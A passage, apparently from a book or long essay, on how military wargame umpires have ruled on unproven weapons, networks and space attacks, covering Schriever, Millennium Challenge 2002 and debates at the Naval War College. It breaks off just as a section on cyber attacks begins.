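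### The Schriever games of 2001 and 2010

The Air Force held Schriever 2001, its first wargame devoted to space, from 22 to 26 January 2001. SpaceDaily's *Air Force Gains Insight From First Space Wargame* (2001) reports that about 250 military and civilian experts took part in the game, which was set in 2017. Red, which nearly matched Blue in space, threatened a small neighbour called Brown, and Blue intervened.

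Brigadier General Doug Richardson, whose Space Warfare Center had organised the game, called it "an unqualified success" before his staff had analysed most of the data. The first themes he reported were that Red could attack Blue's satellites and that Blue depended heavily on commercial ones. Red's ability to attack satellites was an unsurprising theme, because one of the game's stated purposes was to examine how an enemy could deny satellites to the United States. The details of the scenario remained secret.

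Schriever 2010 was much larger. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hard Lessons at the Schriever Wargame* (2011), some 600 players took part over four days in May 2010 at Nellis Air Force Base, Nevada. The game was set in 2022. Red, a major power resembling China, knocked out the satellites and computer networks of an American ally in the Pacific. When Blue came to the ally's aid, Red attacked Blue's satellites and networks too.

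Counterspace weapons are any means of disabling, jamming or destroying satellites or their ground links. The game's science team considered some unusual ones, including a "grappler", a small satellite that attaches itself to another and sends it tumbling. Others would ram their targets or damage them with microwaves.

Deciding what Blue learns about an attack with weapons like these is as hard as deciding whether the attack works. Lieutenant General Larry James, who took part, said that an object may have been in orbit for months or years without anyone knowing its purpose. Solar storms can also disrupt satellites, and an operator without the right sensor cannot rule out an attack. If an umpire announces that Red has disabled a satellite, Blue's players learn the cause and the culprit, which they might not know in a real war. Telling them only that the satellite has stopped responding would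 be more realistic.

Blue reacted slowly throughout the game and Red kept the initiative, partly because of how the game was designed. Colonel Roger Vincent, whose centre ran the game, said that a much smaller group made Red's decisions and had settled in advance what would trigger its actions, while Blue's side imitated the whole American decision-making system. The 2000 Naval War College game had produced the opposite result when a small, fast cell played Blue's leadership. Neither game can show which side would decide faster in a war, because the designers of both games largely determined how quickly each side could decide.

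The players now had the same problem the umpires had faced earlier. Officers from the Air Force's Pacific command wrote afterwards that military leaders and the National Security Council had found it hard to predict the full impact of Red's attacks. At one point Blue understood the state of Red's command system better than its own. This was 13 years after Armitage's question, and the players now included many space specialists.

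Blue's satellite services also stayed badly reduced until well after the fighting ended, whereas the 1997 war ended before the losses could matter. As one remedy, the players tried sharing satellites with allies and private companies, whose representatives joined a combined operations centre. James called this one of the game's clear successes. Sharing gives Blue a backup, but the umpire has more to work out, such as how much capacity each partner can spare and whether its government will allow military use.

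### Losing a constellation

In 2022 the wargame designer Jeremy Sepinsky was still asking what it means for a force to lose a constellation, a group of satellites that work together. The harm is not proportional to the number of satellites lost. The first few GPS losses would do little harm, because a receiver can usually pick up more than the four satellites it needs, but later losses would open longer and longer gaps in coverage.

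Some commercial networks have thousands of satellites, so destroying one has almost no effect on service. But a fault in the software or ground equipment can cut off many users at once. In 2022, hackers did this to the Viasat network by disabling modems, leaving the satellite unharmed. An umpire therefore needs a curve for each constellation that relates damage to loss of service. Engineers can calculate much of that curve if they know the satellites' orbits and design.

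Umpires have no comparable way to calculate what people will do. A brigade may need an hour or a week to adjust to paper maps and radio. A government may treat a dead satellite as an act of war or as a technical fault. After the 2010 game, James asked whether jamming or destroying a satellite crossed a "red line". Bilsborough (2020), in *More Space Wargames, Please*, asked much the same about a missile fired at a vital communications satellite. Space games and workshops continued in 2025 and 2026, but secrecy around the 2025 Schriever game and US Space Command's games makes it hard for outsiders to learn how the umpires ruled.

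Trials could replace some of the guesses. Troops can train with GPS jammed while observers count how many units get lost and how many weapons miss, much as the interwar Navy counted bomb hits. Haffa and Patton suggested following a game with an experiment to measure what a space-based radar adds to the sensors forces already have. But an exercise usually lasts days or weeks, and the troops know the signals will come back, so its results would be a better guide to the first days without satellites than to the sixth month.

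## Unproven weapons and networked forces, 1998–2002

Observers can count how many units get lost when GPS fails, because troops already use GPS. In the late 1990s, the US armed services also made heavy use in their annual wargames of advanced munitions with little or no record in war, and of command networks that nobody had built. Umpires had no comparable observations of how these systems performed, so they had to choose a figure for performance themselves, and sometimes they used the advertised one.

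### Anti-armour munitions

One edition of Global Engagement, the Air Force's annual game, tested a plan to stop an invading army short of its objectives by sending a small force of fighters to primitive bases near the war. Haffa and Patton explain that the plan would work only if the fighters' anti-armour munitions destroyed a large share of their targets and transport aircraft delivered those munitions just as the bases needed them.

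Earlier that year, RAND researchers had found that the munitions might achieve only a fraction of their advertised kill probability against a clever enemy in difficult terrain. The umpires based their rulings on model runs done before the game, which used the advertised figure.

Haffa and Patton give no numbers, so the ones in this table are illustrative. Blue must destroy 300 vehicles within eight days, and transport aircraft bring it 100 munitions a day.

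| | Kill probability 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munitions needed on average | 500 | 750 | 1,500 |
| Days of deliveries | 5 | 7.5 | 15 |
| Vehicles destroyed by day eight | 300 | 300 | 160 |
| Munitions per vehicle for at least a 90% chance of a kill | 3 | 5 | 11 |

The average number of munitions needed is 300 divided by the kill probability, so a drop from 0.6 to 0.2 triples that number. Blue then needs 15 days of deliveries but has only eight, so nearly half of Red's vehicles get through.

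The first three rows assume that pilots can see which vehicles they have already hit. If they can't, they must fire several munitions at each vehicle to be reasonably sure of killing it. The chance that n munitions all fail is (1 − p)^n, where p is the kill probability of each munition, so a 90% chance of a kill takes three munitions at 0.6 and eleven at 0.2. The lower probability therefore requires a supply of munitions nearly four times as large.

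Because the umpires never used a low figure, nobody had to ask whether the transport aircraft could keep up. The plan was judged workable, but Haffa and Patton point out that the game had not seriously tested it on either of the points that mattered most. They thought the Air Force was buying too many short-range fighters and too few long-range bombers, so they had a reason to notice when a fighter plan was tested too lightly, but their criticism of the ruling holds whichever aircraft one prefers.

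The optimistic figure had some support. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Hit, Win*, from 1999, describes a study in which long-range weapons with advanced anti-armour munitions rapidly halted armoured invasions, provided that the terrain had few forests and cities. RAND (2000) began a study of mixed terrain because simulations had shown the munitions doing much worse there. RAND's analysts had expected a worse result, but not by so much. Both findings can be right, but an umpire who takes a kill probability estimated for desert and applies it to a wooded valley is making a new guess.

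### "Make stuff up"

In another Air Force game, Future Capabilities, Blue and Red made strategic choices that the modellers had not foreseen. The computers crashed, and the models fell too far behind the day's events to catch up. Haffa and Patton report that the lead umpire turned to what they call the "MSU" model, for "make stuff up".

Red had fired many cruise missiles at Blue's forward bases, and the umpires needed to estimate Blue's losses. They used computer runs from before the game to set limits on the estimate. For example, if 50 missiles destroyed 10 aircraft in one run and 200 missiles destroyed 50 in another, then 120 missiles in the game should destroy between 10 and 50, as long as more missiles never do less damage and the bases are equally well defended in all three cases. A straight line between the two runs gives about 29.

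The limits still leave the umpire a lot of discretion. A ruling of 15 aircraft would fall within them and favor Blue, and Haffa and Patton concede that the actual estimate was "somewhat favorable". The limits also fail if Red does something that neither run covered, such as firing 400 missiles or catching the aircraft while they refuel. This is a real danger because unforeseen choices had overwhelmed the models.

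Both rulings relied on runs from before the game, but this one was better than the one on the anti-armour munitions because the umpires explained their reasoning to the players at the next morning's briefing. A player who thought the losses too low could say so. In the Global Engagement game, senior Blue players didn't know that the results depended on a disputed kill probability.

More computing power would not necessarily have helped. Bracken and Shubik (2001), in *War Gaming in the Information Age*, argued that new technology had added problems to wargaming and made some of the old ones harder. They also complained that complicated models are harder to inspect, a point Haffa and Patton repeat. A player can dispute an assumption that appears as a line in a results table, but few players can find the same assumption inside a large program.

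### Why a network is hard to adjudicate

A munition has a kill probability, even if nobody knows what it is, but umpires had no comparable number for network-centric warfare, a popular idea in the US Navy at the time. Supporters of the idea expected that if every part of a force could see what every other part saw, commanders would decide so quickly that the enemy could not keep up.

Rubel (2001), in *War-Gaming Network-centric Warfare*, accepted that conventional games could be reasonably valid but argued that they could not fully explore network-centric warfare. Rubel thought the only way to game it was to build an actual network of players who shared the same awareness of the battle.

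If each move in a wargame covers six hours, a staff that decides in ten minutes gains nothing over one that takes five hours, because both hand in their orders at the same time. The umpire could make up for this by, for example, giving Blue two moves for every one of Red's. But then the umpire has assumed that the network doubles Blue's speed, which is the claim the game should be testing.

The Naval War College tried something close to Rubel's solution in August 2000. *Global 2000* (Watman, 2001) describes a game of about 600 players and guests in which the players had linked computers and could post, read and edit whatever they liked. Within an hour they had filled the network's capacity with large files and illustrated briefings. Anyone could alter and repost a message, including a commander's orders, and players soon could not tell which version of an order was real. The staff had to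 bring in rules. An umpire awarding a speed bonus would not have ruled that Blue had lost track of its own orders.

Watman acknowledges that the players had little training and that the network may have been badly designed, so another network might have worked better. The game was still a fair test of how these players used this network, because they actually used it.

The game was a much weaker test of whether networked forces win, because its real players were sharing information from an imaginary sensor grid whose performance somebody had assumed. The grid was Blue's most valuable asset. It found Red's troops while they were massing for an attack. Red attacked the grid early on, but it kept working well enough for Blue to inflict damage from which Red never recovered.

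Global 2000 is almost certainly the game whose leadership cell Rubel later called too unrealistic. Watman defended the lack of political limits on Blue as a "laboratory condition" that let the network run at its own pace. That choice is reasonable for studying how staffs handle information. Watman did not generalise from Blue's victory, and described the results as observations for other researchers to test.

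### Millennium Challenge 2002

Two years later, the Pentagon's Millennium Challenge combined imagined weapons, a working network and real troops. Joint Forces Command, the US headquarters in charge of experiments involving all the services, ran the event from 24 July to 15 August 2002. It cost about $250 million and involved 13,500 people. Players fought most of the war on 42 linked computer models, while the troops landed, parachuted and drove at nine US sites.

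The official purpose of the exercise, according to U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, was to assess whether a force drawn from all the services could carry out "rapid decisive operations" within the decade. Commanders hoped such operations would win in weeks a war that would otherwise take months. One of their main tools was operational net assessment, which pooled intelligence to show the enemy as a set of connected systems and predict the effects of attacking each part. Participants writing in Small Wars Journal say that independent analysts had seen the main concepts in smaller trials and recommended scrapping them.

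The scenario was set in 2007. Blue had a staff of 350, according to War on the Rocks, and Red had 90 people under Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general. Van Riper played a rogue general who controlled the south of a country on the Persian Gulf.

Some of Blue's weapons did not exist yet. In a secret 2002 report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, which the Pentagon partly declassified in 2024, Van Riper complained that Red had to justify each of its weapons in detail while Blue received an airborne laser and several unfinished missile defences. Blue fired 67 more interceptors than it could have owned even if the first batch of 50 had arrived a year early. Van Riper warned against drawing any conclusions from Blue's apparent success in shooting down ballistic missiles. He thought the models were too crude to show whether most of the other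 imagined weapons had made a difference.

#### The attack and the ruling

Blue had sent Red what amounted to an ultimatum, and the United States had publicly adopted a policy of striking threats first. Van Riper decided to strike before Blue could. Red sent its sensitive orders by courier and signalled to aircraft with lights, which left Blue few electronic communications to intercept. On 26 July about two thirds of the aircraft assigned to the attack flew a rehearsal over land, and Blue did not react.

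Red then fired missiles at the fleet from aircraft and commercial ships. *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, by Jones of the Washington Post, reports that the fleet lost 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, in ten minutes. OpAnalytics' *Technology Seminar War Games* (2020) reports that it lost 16 warships to missiles and many more vessels to small boats, some of them on suicide missions.

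The computers had recorded the missile hits, and a retired naval officer with 30 years in surface ships judged the damage they would have caused. Control overruled him, declared four ships destroyed, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship, and "refloated" the rest. According to Van Riper, control reached this number by working backwards from the ships Blue needed to carry on, not by reassessing the damage.

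Further rules on 29 July let Blue, but not Red, start ground fights at night. That day the exercise director also began giving orders directly to Van Riper's chief of staff. Control had some of Red's air-defence units switch on their radars so that Blue could find and bomb them, and planned to turn the units off in the simulation if that failed. It refused Red's requests to use chemical weapons. When Blue's planners found they lacked the strength to take four islands, control had Red surrender two of them. Van Riper gave up command of Red and stayed on as an adviser. He concluded that the result had been "preordained" from 31 July at the latest, and that the event had been useful only as training.

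#### The command's defence

General Kernan, who led Joint Forces Command, and Major General Cash, who ran its experiments, answered these criticisms at a Pentagon briefing, published as *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). Kernan admitted that Red had sunk the fleet but blamed the way the exercise combined real and simulated forces. Real ships had to stay in peacetime training lanes near the coast. The software moved the simulated fleet to match, so ships that would normally fight from beyond the horizon sat where Red could see them. Their simulated defences had also started shooting at airliners and merchant ships, so controllers had switched that part of the model off.

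Many of the later limits also came from using real troops. Kernan had the large transport aircraft for only 36 hours. If Red had contaminated the landing area with chemicals, a real commander would have waited or gone elsewhere, but neither was possible in the exercise. Cash added that chemical attacks did not suit the character the designers had written for Red's general, though Van Riper thought the character plainly included them.

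Kernan argued more broadly that Millennium Challenge was an experiment, in which winning mattered less than whether the staff could plan and share information. He emphatically denied that anyone had fixed the outcome. He could also point out that two of the four main concepts, including operational net assessment, were judged not ready to adopt after the experiment, whereas a command that only wanted approval for its ideas would probably have passed all four.

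Kernan's account makes the sinking poor evidence of how many ships a real enemy would destroy, but it doesn't discredit the attack entirely. Van Riper reports that the naval expert learned of another fault, which had stopped Blue from shooting down missiles launched by aircraft, and that removing every hit by those missiles lowered the total by one ship. That check did not cover the fleet's position or the defences that controllers had switched off, so the full effect of the model's faults remains unknown.

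The attack also exposed a failure that had little to do with missile hits. Cash said he could see the attack coming because he could watch both sides, while Blue's staff had "absolutely no idea". Blue's commander had suspicions, but they came from talking to other commanders, not from the new intelligence tool. Joint Forces Command accepted this useful finding.

Refloating the fleet was also defensible, because thousands of troops were waiting to train and needed ships to land them. U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (2002) compared the episode to the Midway rehearsal, where the Japanese also brought back a sunken carrier. In both cases the harm came from what the organisers did with the result. Control could have recorded the sinking as the end of one game and openly begun a second with an intact fleet. Instead it recorded a loss of four ships, and according to Jones the official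 report described the loss of the carrier group as only "moderately unsuccessful". The fighting after 29 July could still show how well Blue's staff communicated, but not that rapid decisive operations would beat an enemy who was free to respond.

### Testing a hopeful assumption

The naval expert's second count was a small sensitivity run, in which an umpire changes one assumption and rules again to see whether the outcome changes. This method would have suited the anti-armour case well. With 800 munitions arriving in eight days and 300 vehicles to destroy, the illustrative plan works only if the kill probability is at least 300/800, or 0.375. The umpires would only have had to judge whether 0.375 was believable in that terrain, without knowing the exact figure, and RAND's work gave them good reason to doubt it.

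This takes a few minutes when the outcome is a sum, but far longer when people have to decide again, because players who lose a fleet on the third day will fight differently from players who don't. According to an article on the naval website CIMSEC, several games under the same rules could show how different factors affect one another, but large games are hard to repeat. The Naval War College could hold a game the size of Global 2000 only once a year. Sensitivity runs also test only the assumptions somebody thinks to vary. An analyst could have tried a dozen values for the accuracy of Blue's eavesdropping without considering that Red might use messengers instead.

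Haffa and Patton proposed that umpires attach a level of confidence to the results they show. A ruling might read "Blue destroys all 300 vehicles; low confidence, because the kill probability is disputed". This is the easiest remedy, and it would have warned the senior Blue players that their success depended on a doubtful number. But play still has to continue from a single outcome, so the warning is most useful to the people who write up the game. The level of confidence is also itself a guess when the weapon is untested. RAND's analysts knew that mixed terrain would reduce the munitions' effect, but a range based on their expectations would probably still have been too narrow.

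Haffa and Patton also proposed playing a concept until it fails, as a carmaker might run an engine without an oil change until it seizes. Cash claimed the same attitude, saying "I want the concept to fail". In one Navy game, by contrast, Blue's commander stayed out of shallow water for fear of mines and submarines. There weren't any, and Blue won, but the Navy learned nothing about whether its ships could survive there.

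Any plan fails if the umpire is harsh enough, so a failure is informative only when the conditions that caused it could plausibly occur. The organisers must also be able to accept the failure. Those of Millennium Challenge could not, because the fleet sank in the first days of a three-week programme for which aircraft and troops were already booked. Kernan said afterwards that he would rather test many such concepts in simulation alone, where the staff can stop, go back and try again.

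The Pentagon's Dynamic Commitment games, which began in 1996, show that this can work. Players had to respond to a series of crises, drawn from a pool of about 50, until they ran short of certain specialised aircraft, including the EA-6B, which jams enemy radar. The official defence review of the time acknowledged the strain but said the Pentagon was managing these aircraft effectively. In 1999 the air war over Kosovo stretched the same aircraft to their limits.

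## The case against the neutral umpire, 2004–2022

In Millennium Challenge, control openly overruled an umpire, and Van Riper objected. Other games went wrong without such interference because umpires guessed how unfamiliar weapons would perform and did not record their guesses. From 2004 to 2022, wargamers at the Naval War College and elsewhere argued about how much those guesses determine a game's result and what to do about it.

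### A catalogue of failures

In 2003 Rubel wrote an unpublished essay on five ways organisations misuse wargames. Stephen Downes-Martin, a colleague at the college, added to the list, and further discussion led to a report, *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004). *Wargame Pathologies* defined a pathology as the reason a game fails to meet objectives that a game could have met. It divided a game into ten elements, including its scenario, models, rules, participants and analysis, and listed the ways each can fail.

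A model can be wrong, but it can also be so hard to inspect that players reject its correct results or umpires accept its incorrect ones. Whether a model is good enough also depends on the game, since a crude model of air combat may be adequate for a game about supplies but not for one about air combat.

Rubel's essay, which the report reprints, describes a game for students from several war colleges in which Blue's air commanders kept complaining about the results. The staff investigated and found that the computer model gave Blue's tactical aircraft only 25% effectiveness at night. A programmer had written that rule before infrared imaging and night-vision goggles came into use, and no later update had removed it.

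Players can also exploit flaws in a game. One naval officer playing NAVTAG, a computer training game, kept his radars off until the program switched from two-minute turns to 30-second turns. The switch gave him a warning of incoming missiles that a real captain would not get, so he turned the radars on and fired at the missiles.

The failure most relevant to new weapons is what Rubel calls the hand wave, in which umpires let something happen without checking that it is possible. They might, for example, let a Marine brigade join up with its stored equipment at sea, although nobody has shown that this can be done. Rubel accepts hand waves in games about future weapons, as long as umpires write down their main assumptions so that analysts can trace results back to those assumptions.

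Rubel also wanted umpires to give players better explanations. An umpire may tell Blue what percentage of its force it lost but not why, and then answer questions by telling Blue to stay out of the "tactical weeds". The gap in Blue's knowledge then comes from the umpire's lack of time rather than from the enemy, so it is not a realistic fog of war.

Another problem arises when control skips several weeks to reach a later phase of the war. The umpires have to assume what the players would have decided in the meantime, so they end up writing part of the game's story themselves. Rubel would rather let some games end unfinished and pick up from the same point in a later game.

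Weuve and colleagues treat most of these failures as faults that a careful designer can prevent. Their appendix lists about twenty pathologies, of which only two concern the rulings themselves: oversimplified assessments and undocumented hand waves. Downes-Martin, who co-wrote the report, came to believe that the problems with rulings were much more fundamental.

### The umpire as the dominant player

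Downes-Martin set out the argument in his 2013 article, *Adjudication*, and more bluntly in a 2011 conference paper. He starts from the contrast with ordinary combat, where umpires know from physics and past battles roughly what could happen. When a missile boat attacks a destroyer, for example, they only have to roll a die or choose among the possible outcomes.

Suppose instead that Red explodes a nuclear weapon at sea as a warning, and Blue broadcasts evidence that Red's leaders nearly killed their own sailors. Downes-Martin points out that nobody has fought an information war during a regional nuclear conflict, so the umpires have no past cases to count. They must first decide what could happen, such as protests, a coup, a surge of support for Red's government, or nothing. Then they must decide which of these happens and how much of it Blue finds out.

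The umpires usually make that choice to serve the sponsor's objectives. If the sponsor wants to know how Blue would handle a coup in a nuclear-armed state, the umpires may rule that one has begun. To steer the game this way, they have to forecast what the players will do next, even though the game is held because nobody knows how people would behave in such a crisis.

Bringing in experts doesn't solve the problem, because they have no experience of such a war either. Downes-Martin asks why, if the experts did know more than the players, they shouldn't play instead. He concludes that the umpires are making up the rules as they go, "from a position of ignorance", and that they are the dominant players because they also control what everyone learns.

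Analysts usually record only what the official players decide. They may report that Blue backed down after a coup in Red without mentioning that the umpires came up with the coup. Readers will then take Blue's retreat as evidence of how Blue would behave, when it may mostly reflect what the umpires believe about coups.

In *Wargame players don't know that they don't know*, Downes-Martin (2009) adds that the people involved are unlikely to notice their own ignorance. He recalls a game called Unified Course 04, in which several players claimed world-class expertise in 20 or more new concepts. He also cites psychological research in which the least competent quarter of people tended to rate themselves above average, and other research in which older, experienced people overestimated their control of events. The latter finding may apply to umpires and their advisers, who are often senior people.

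Research on overconfidence is a good reason to distrust an umpire's confidence, but it can't show how wrong a particular ruling is. Researchers identify overconfidence by comparing a person's answer with the correct one, and nobody has the correct answer for a war that has never happened.

### The remedy and its weaknesses

Downes-Martin proposes that analysts treat umpires and their advisers as players and study their decisions too. He also wants games to focus on what players believe rather than what they decide. He argues that people cannot reliably predict what they would do with different information, so a player's decision in a game is poor evidence of what they would decide in a war. Beliefs tend to survive contrary evidence, so a belief that a player holds in the game will probably persist in a crisis.

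The college used the second idea in a 2009 nuclear game that it ran for US Strategic Command and one of its own research groups. After each move, analysts compared the message one side meant to send with the message the other side received. If Blue sends submarines to sea to show resolve and Red thinks Blue is about to attack, that misunderstanding is a finding, whether or not any missile would have hit its target.

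But the umpires decide how much of Blue's action Red can see. If they leave out Blue's announcement that the submarines are on an exercise, they may cause the misunderstanding themselves. The 2009 design did not collect the same information from the umpires, although Downes-Martin says it could easily have done so. Without it, analysts can't always tell whether Red or the umpires caused a misunderstanding.

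Downes-Martin also calls the claim that beliefs predict behaviour a hypothesis. In a chart in the 2011 paper, he concedes that what people say about their beliefs is unreliable, so analysts would have to infer beliefs from what players do, including the decisions he considers untrustworthy.

His argument is also too sweeping because few problems are new in every part. In the nuclear example, the umpires have test data for the blast but not for how Red's public would react. His criticism applies fully only to the ruling on the public's reaction, and a good record would separate the two rulings.

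Studying the umpires also doesn't improve the ruling. The players still have to respond to the invented coup, and only the people who read the report afterwards benefit. In the 2009 notes, Downes-Martin suggests gaming only a few new concepts, repeatedly and with the same core players, so that somebody gains experience of them, which could help during play. Turnitsa describes limiting the umpires' power in games meant for discovery by having them report only effects that a player could observe. Each side then judges for itself whether its plan is working, even if both conclude that they are winning.

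People other than umpires can also quietly change a game. *The Three Witches of War Gaming* (Downes-Martin, 2014) describes a retired three-star officer who led a team of players and redesigned the game while it was under way, which seriously damaged the results for its four-star sponsor. In *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017), a working group that Downes-Martin chaired recommends broader safeguards, including that an independent board review the rulings and that sponsors never act as umpires. One of the group's teams also wanted written rules that the sponsor had approved, but a sponsor who may not rule on a missile attack could then still influence the result by approving a generous kill probability beforehand.

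### Hundreds of orders and two hours

In February 2022 the Naval War College held an online forum on adjudication for about 40 wargamers. *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches* (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022) summarises the talks, which show that umpires often have little time to keep the careful records that Rubel and Downes-Martin wanted.

Pete Pellegrino, the college's lead umpire, cited a large game, Global 14B, in which players submitted an average of 683 orders a move. The umpires turned these into 214 pieces of feedback. When the college plays two moves a day, umpires have about two hours to rule on each move. Sorting the orders can take up to a third of that, leaving as little as 80 minutes, or about seven seconds an order if they are handled one at a time. Even 20 umpires working in parallel would then have less than two and a half minutes for each order.

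Many orders in a game like this are probably routine, but if even one in ten involves a doubtful assumption, the umpires would have nearly 70 assumptions to write down each move. Playing one move a day would give them more time, but Pellegrino warned that it risks tiring the players and the experts.

Will Startin described a much slower series that the Navy Warfare Development Command has run since 2012, mostly by email. Players have two weeks to plan each move, and the umpires have two weeks to rule on it. The white cell can ask what an unclear order means, and a lead umpire checks that each ruling is fair and that the team can explain it. Startin also counts the white cell as a player and has added checks on its power. This approach is close to what Downes-Martin proposed.

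At that pace each move takes about a month, so a game has only two to four moves. Startin admitted that distant players are harder to keep interested. The extra time lets umpires reason more carefully and explain their decisions, but it can't supply data that doesn't exist. Startin had also found no satisfactory software for interpreting what players intend. Designers later tried language models for this task.

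Pellegrino's talk dealt mostly with quarrels between experts. When the report players receive after a move isn't what they expected, they often decide that the umpires don't understand the subject, and the umpires think the same of the players. Pellegrino calls this "SME on SME violence" (SME stands for subject-matter expert). Some players then stop taking the game seriously.

Some of these complaints are mistaken. A captain who doesn't know that Red has moved a submarine may find the loss of a ship absurd. Other complaints reflect real differences in experience that nobody can settle. Pellegrino doubted that anyone could tell him how to repel 20 bombers from the sea, because today's officers have practised in peacetime and have only a theory of how such a fight would go. He added that experts still follow rules, but ones drawn from their own careers. Raymond had made much the same complaint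 in 1881.

At the college, umpires try to reduce the quarrels by telling players in advance how they will make rulings and by talking through the steps of each ruling among themselves. But the players and umpires may never meet, so a player who disagrees with a ruling may not hear the reasoning behind it.

### Open debate and open tables

Jeremy Sepinsky of CNA, a research organisation that works for the Navy, proposes a debate-style method descended from the matrix game. Players defend their plans, and experts on the relevant kinds of warfare discuss in front of everyone what would happen until they agree on a plausible outcome. Sepinsky recommends the method for small games on unexplored subjects, where nobody knows which factors a model should include.

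This deals with Rubel's complaint about unexplained rulings, because the players hear the reasons, but it is less certain to make the rulings accurate. Sepinsky argued that confidence in a ruling should rise with the number of experts and how much they know, but extra experts help only if they make different mistakes. Suppose ten experts estimate an attack's chance of success, and each is typically wrong by 20 percentage points. The average of their estimates will typically be wrong by about six points (20/√10) if their errors are independent, but by about 20 if all ten learned the same mistaken doctrine. Shared mistakes are a serious risk with an untested weapon because no battle has exposed them.

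Debate, like the matrix game, is slow and favours confident speakers. No panel could get through 683 orders in two hours. Jeff Appleget of the Naval Postgraduate School warned that experts who can't agree can delay a game badly, and advised testing the panel beforehand. Sepinsky himself found it hard to use the method for surveillance or for the effects of cyber and space attacks.

In the college's Halsey games, umpires assess every shot, singly or in groups, mostly from spreadsheets open to all the teams. The Halsey Alfa programme, which began in 2003, studies a war in the Pacific against a navy nearly as strong as the American one, and Halsey Bravo studies the Middle East. About 15 students play two or three scenarios repeatedly. Craig Koerner, the technical director of Halsey Alfa, said the spreadsheets' figures come from real operations, exercises, weapon tests, intelligence and other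 studies.

Players who could read a table like this would have spotted the 25% figure for night flying before losing aircraft to it. Players can also find patterns over repeated games that they can't see in a single one, as they did between the wars. Koerner said the players learn many ways to "get you killed very quickly".

One source for the tables is a book of results from earlier Halsey games, so a guess made one year could later be mistaken for data. Open tables also let both sides know the odds more exactly than real commanders would. And tables can't help when nobody knows how likely an event is. Koerner gave the example of a headquarters so swamped with reports that it overlooks a vulnerable enemy unit, which he called incredibly hard to model.

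### Matching the ruling to the purpose

Philip Dupree of the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory argued that umpires should base the level of detail in a ruling on the game's purpose. The laboratory sorts its games into four kinds, according to how much its designers already know about a capability, such as a new missile, and about the concept for using it.

| Purpose | Capability and concept | What players do | Product | Rulings |
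|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discover | Both unknown | Discuss | Observations | Illustrative |
| Explore | Both vary | Suggest ideas | A hypothesis | Illustrative |
| Research | One varies, the other is fixed | Play repeatedly | A theory | Good enough to compare options |
| Test | Both fixed | Decide | A recommendation | Detailed |

In Littoral Maneuver, a discovery game, players designed light, medium and heavy landing craft and tried them against a live Red team. Rulings only had to be plausible, because the game was meant to find ideas for future investment. Ender's Shadow was an exploratory game about what a new kind of Marine regiment could do. The umpires used simulations to check that weapons and boats performed to specification. The players found missions for the regiment that nobody had considered.

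Ender's Rise was a research game on how the regiment could move and survive near an enemy, so its umpires needed a finer method. They scored how well Red understood Blue's position, and Red had to say exactly what it was aiming at. The umpires then used the score to rule on each target separately. In a comparison like this, an error that favours one option can reverse the result, but an error that affects every option equally may do little harm. For example, if the umpires overrate all of Red's sensors by the same amount, the best-hidden Blue force may still come out ahead.

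The laboratory rarely runs test games, and normally passes such questions to specialists in modelling or experiments. This is the scheme's most useful feature for new weapons, because it discourages designers from using a game to produce a recommendation when the umpires can offer only illustrative rulings. A sponsor can still treat a hypothesis as a recommendation. Even an illustrative ruling can mislead, since players who see small boats survive too easily will probably build their ideas around them.

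### Player decisions and accurate outcomes

Pellegrino told the forum that anyone who concentrates on the umpires' output rather than the players' decisions has an "eye on the wrong ball". Sepinsky similarly argued that people can't predict their own future decisions, and that the resulting error far outweighs any gain from a more accurate combat model. But he also said that a game's story needs to be accurate because it drives what players decide, which is a reason to care about rulings.

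Suppose Blue uses a new decoy to hide a supply convoy. If the umpire rules that the decoy worked, Blue sends the convoy without escorts. If the umpire rules that it failed, Blue keeps the convoy in port and asks for help. Both decisions are sensible, but the ruling determines which one the analysts can study. If the umpire rules that the decoy worked when a real one would have failed, the analysts don't learn how Blue would respond to the failure it would actually face.

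The problem grows as the game goes on. If three rulings each change the players' course, and each has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is 0.8 cubed, or about 51%. First-move decisions don't depend on any of these rulings. Pellegrino's claim is therefore strongest for early moves and for decisions that players would make however the umpire ruled.

Rubel's essay describes a game in which this kind of error changed what players did. Nobody had told Blue's commanders that one symbol on their shared computer map could stand for several Red units. The umpires reported by text that Blue had destroyed some of these units, but they fell behind and didn't update the map. The commanders noticed the mismatch and stopped trusting the map altogether. An analyst looking only at their decisions might have concluded that commanders distrust shared maps, when these commanders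 were reacting to the umpires' backlog.

At the forum, Pauly described one of the few Cold War games in which players used nuclear weapons. The Red team had submitted a pre-emptive strike order as a contingency, but never got the chance to give the final order itself. One participant said control should have asked Red whether it wanted to go ahead, because drafting such an order is much easier than giving it. Control may therefore have been partly responsible for what looks like the players' decision to use nuclear weapons.

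Designers could find out how much a ruling matters by asking players afterwards what they would have done if it had gone the other way. This takes little effort, but the answers will be unreliable if Downes-Martin is right about how badly people predict their own decisions. A better test would start two Blue teams from the same position and tell one that the decoy had worked and the other that it had failed. If both teams sent the convoy anyway, the ruling would not have affected that decision, and the umpires could spend their two hours on something else. The Naval Postgraduate School did something similar when two Blue teams played the same game at once, one with a new set of undersea systems and one without.

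## Cyber attacks, 2010 to the present

In 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a computer worm that had damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. It showed that a cyber attack, which works through software and computer networks, could break physical equipment. Some military games already included cyber attacks, such as the viruses that Blue inserted into Red's control systems in 1997, but few designers studied them closely. In *Playing the Future*, Curry (2026) recalls writing about cyber wargames with Major Tom Mouat of the British Army in 2014 and finding almost no other work on them among professional wargamers.

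Many more cyber games followed. Their umpires couldn't borrow a hit rate from a firing range, and they have tried several substitutes for one.

### Why cyber attacks resist a results table

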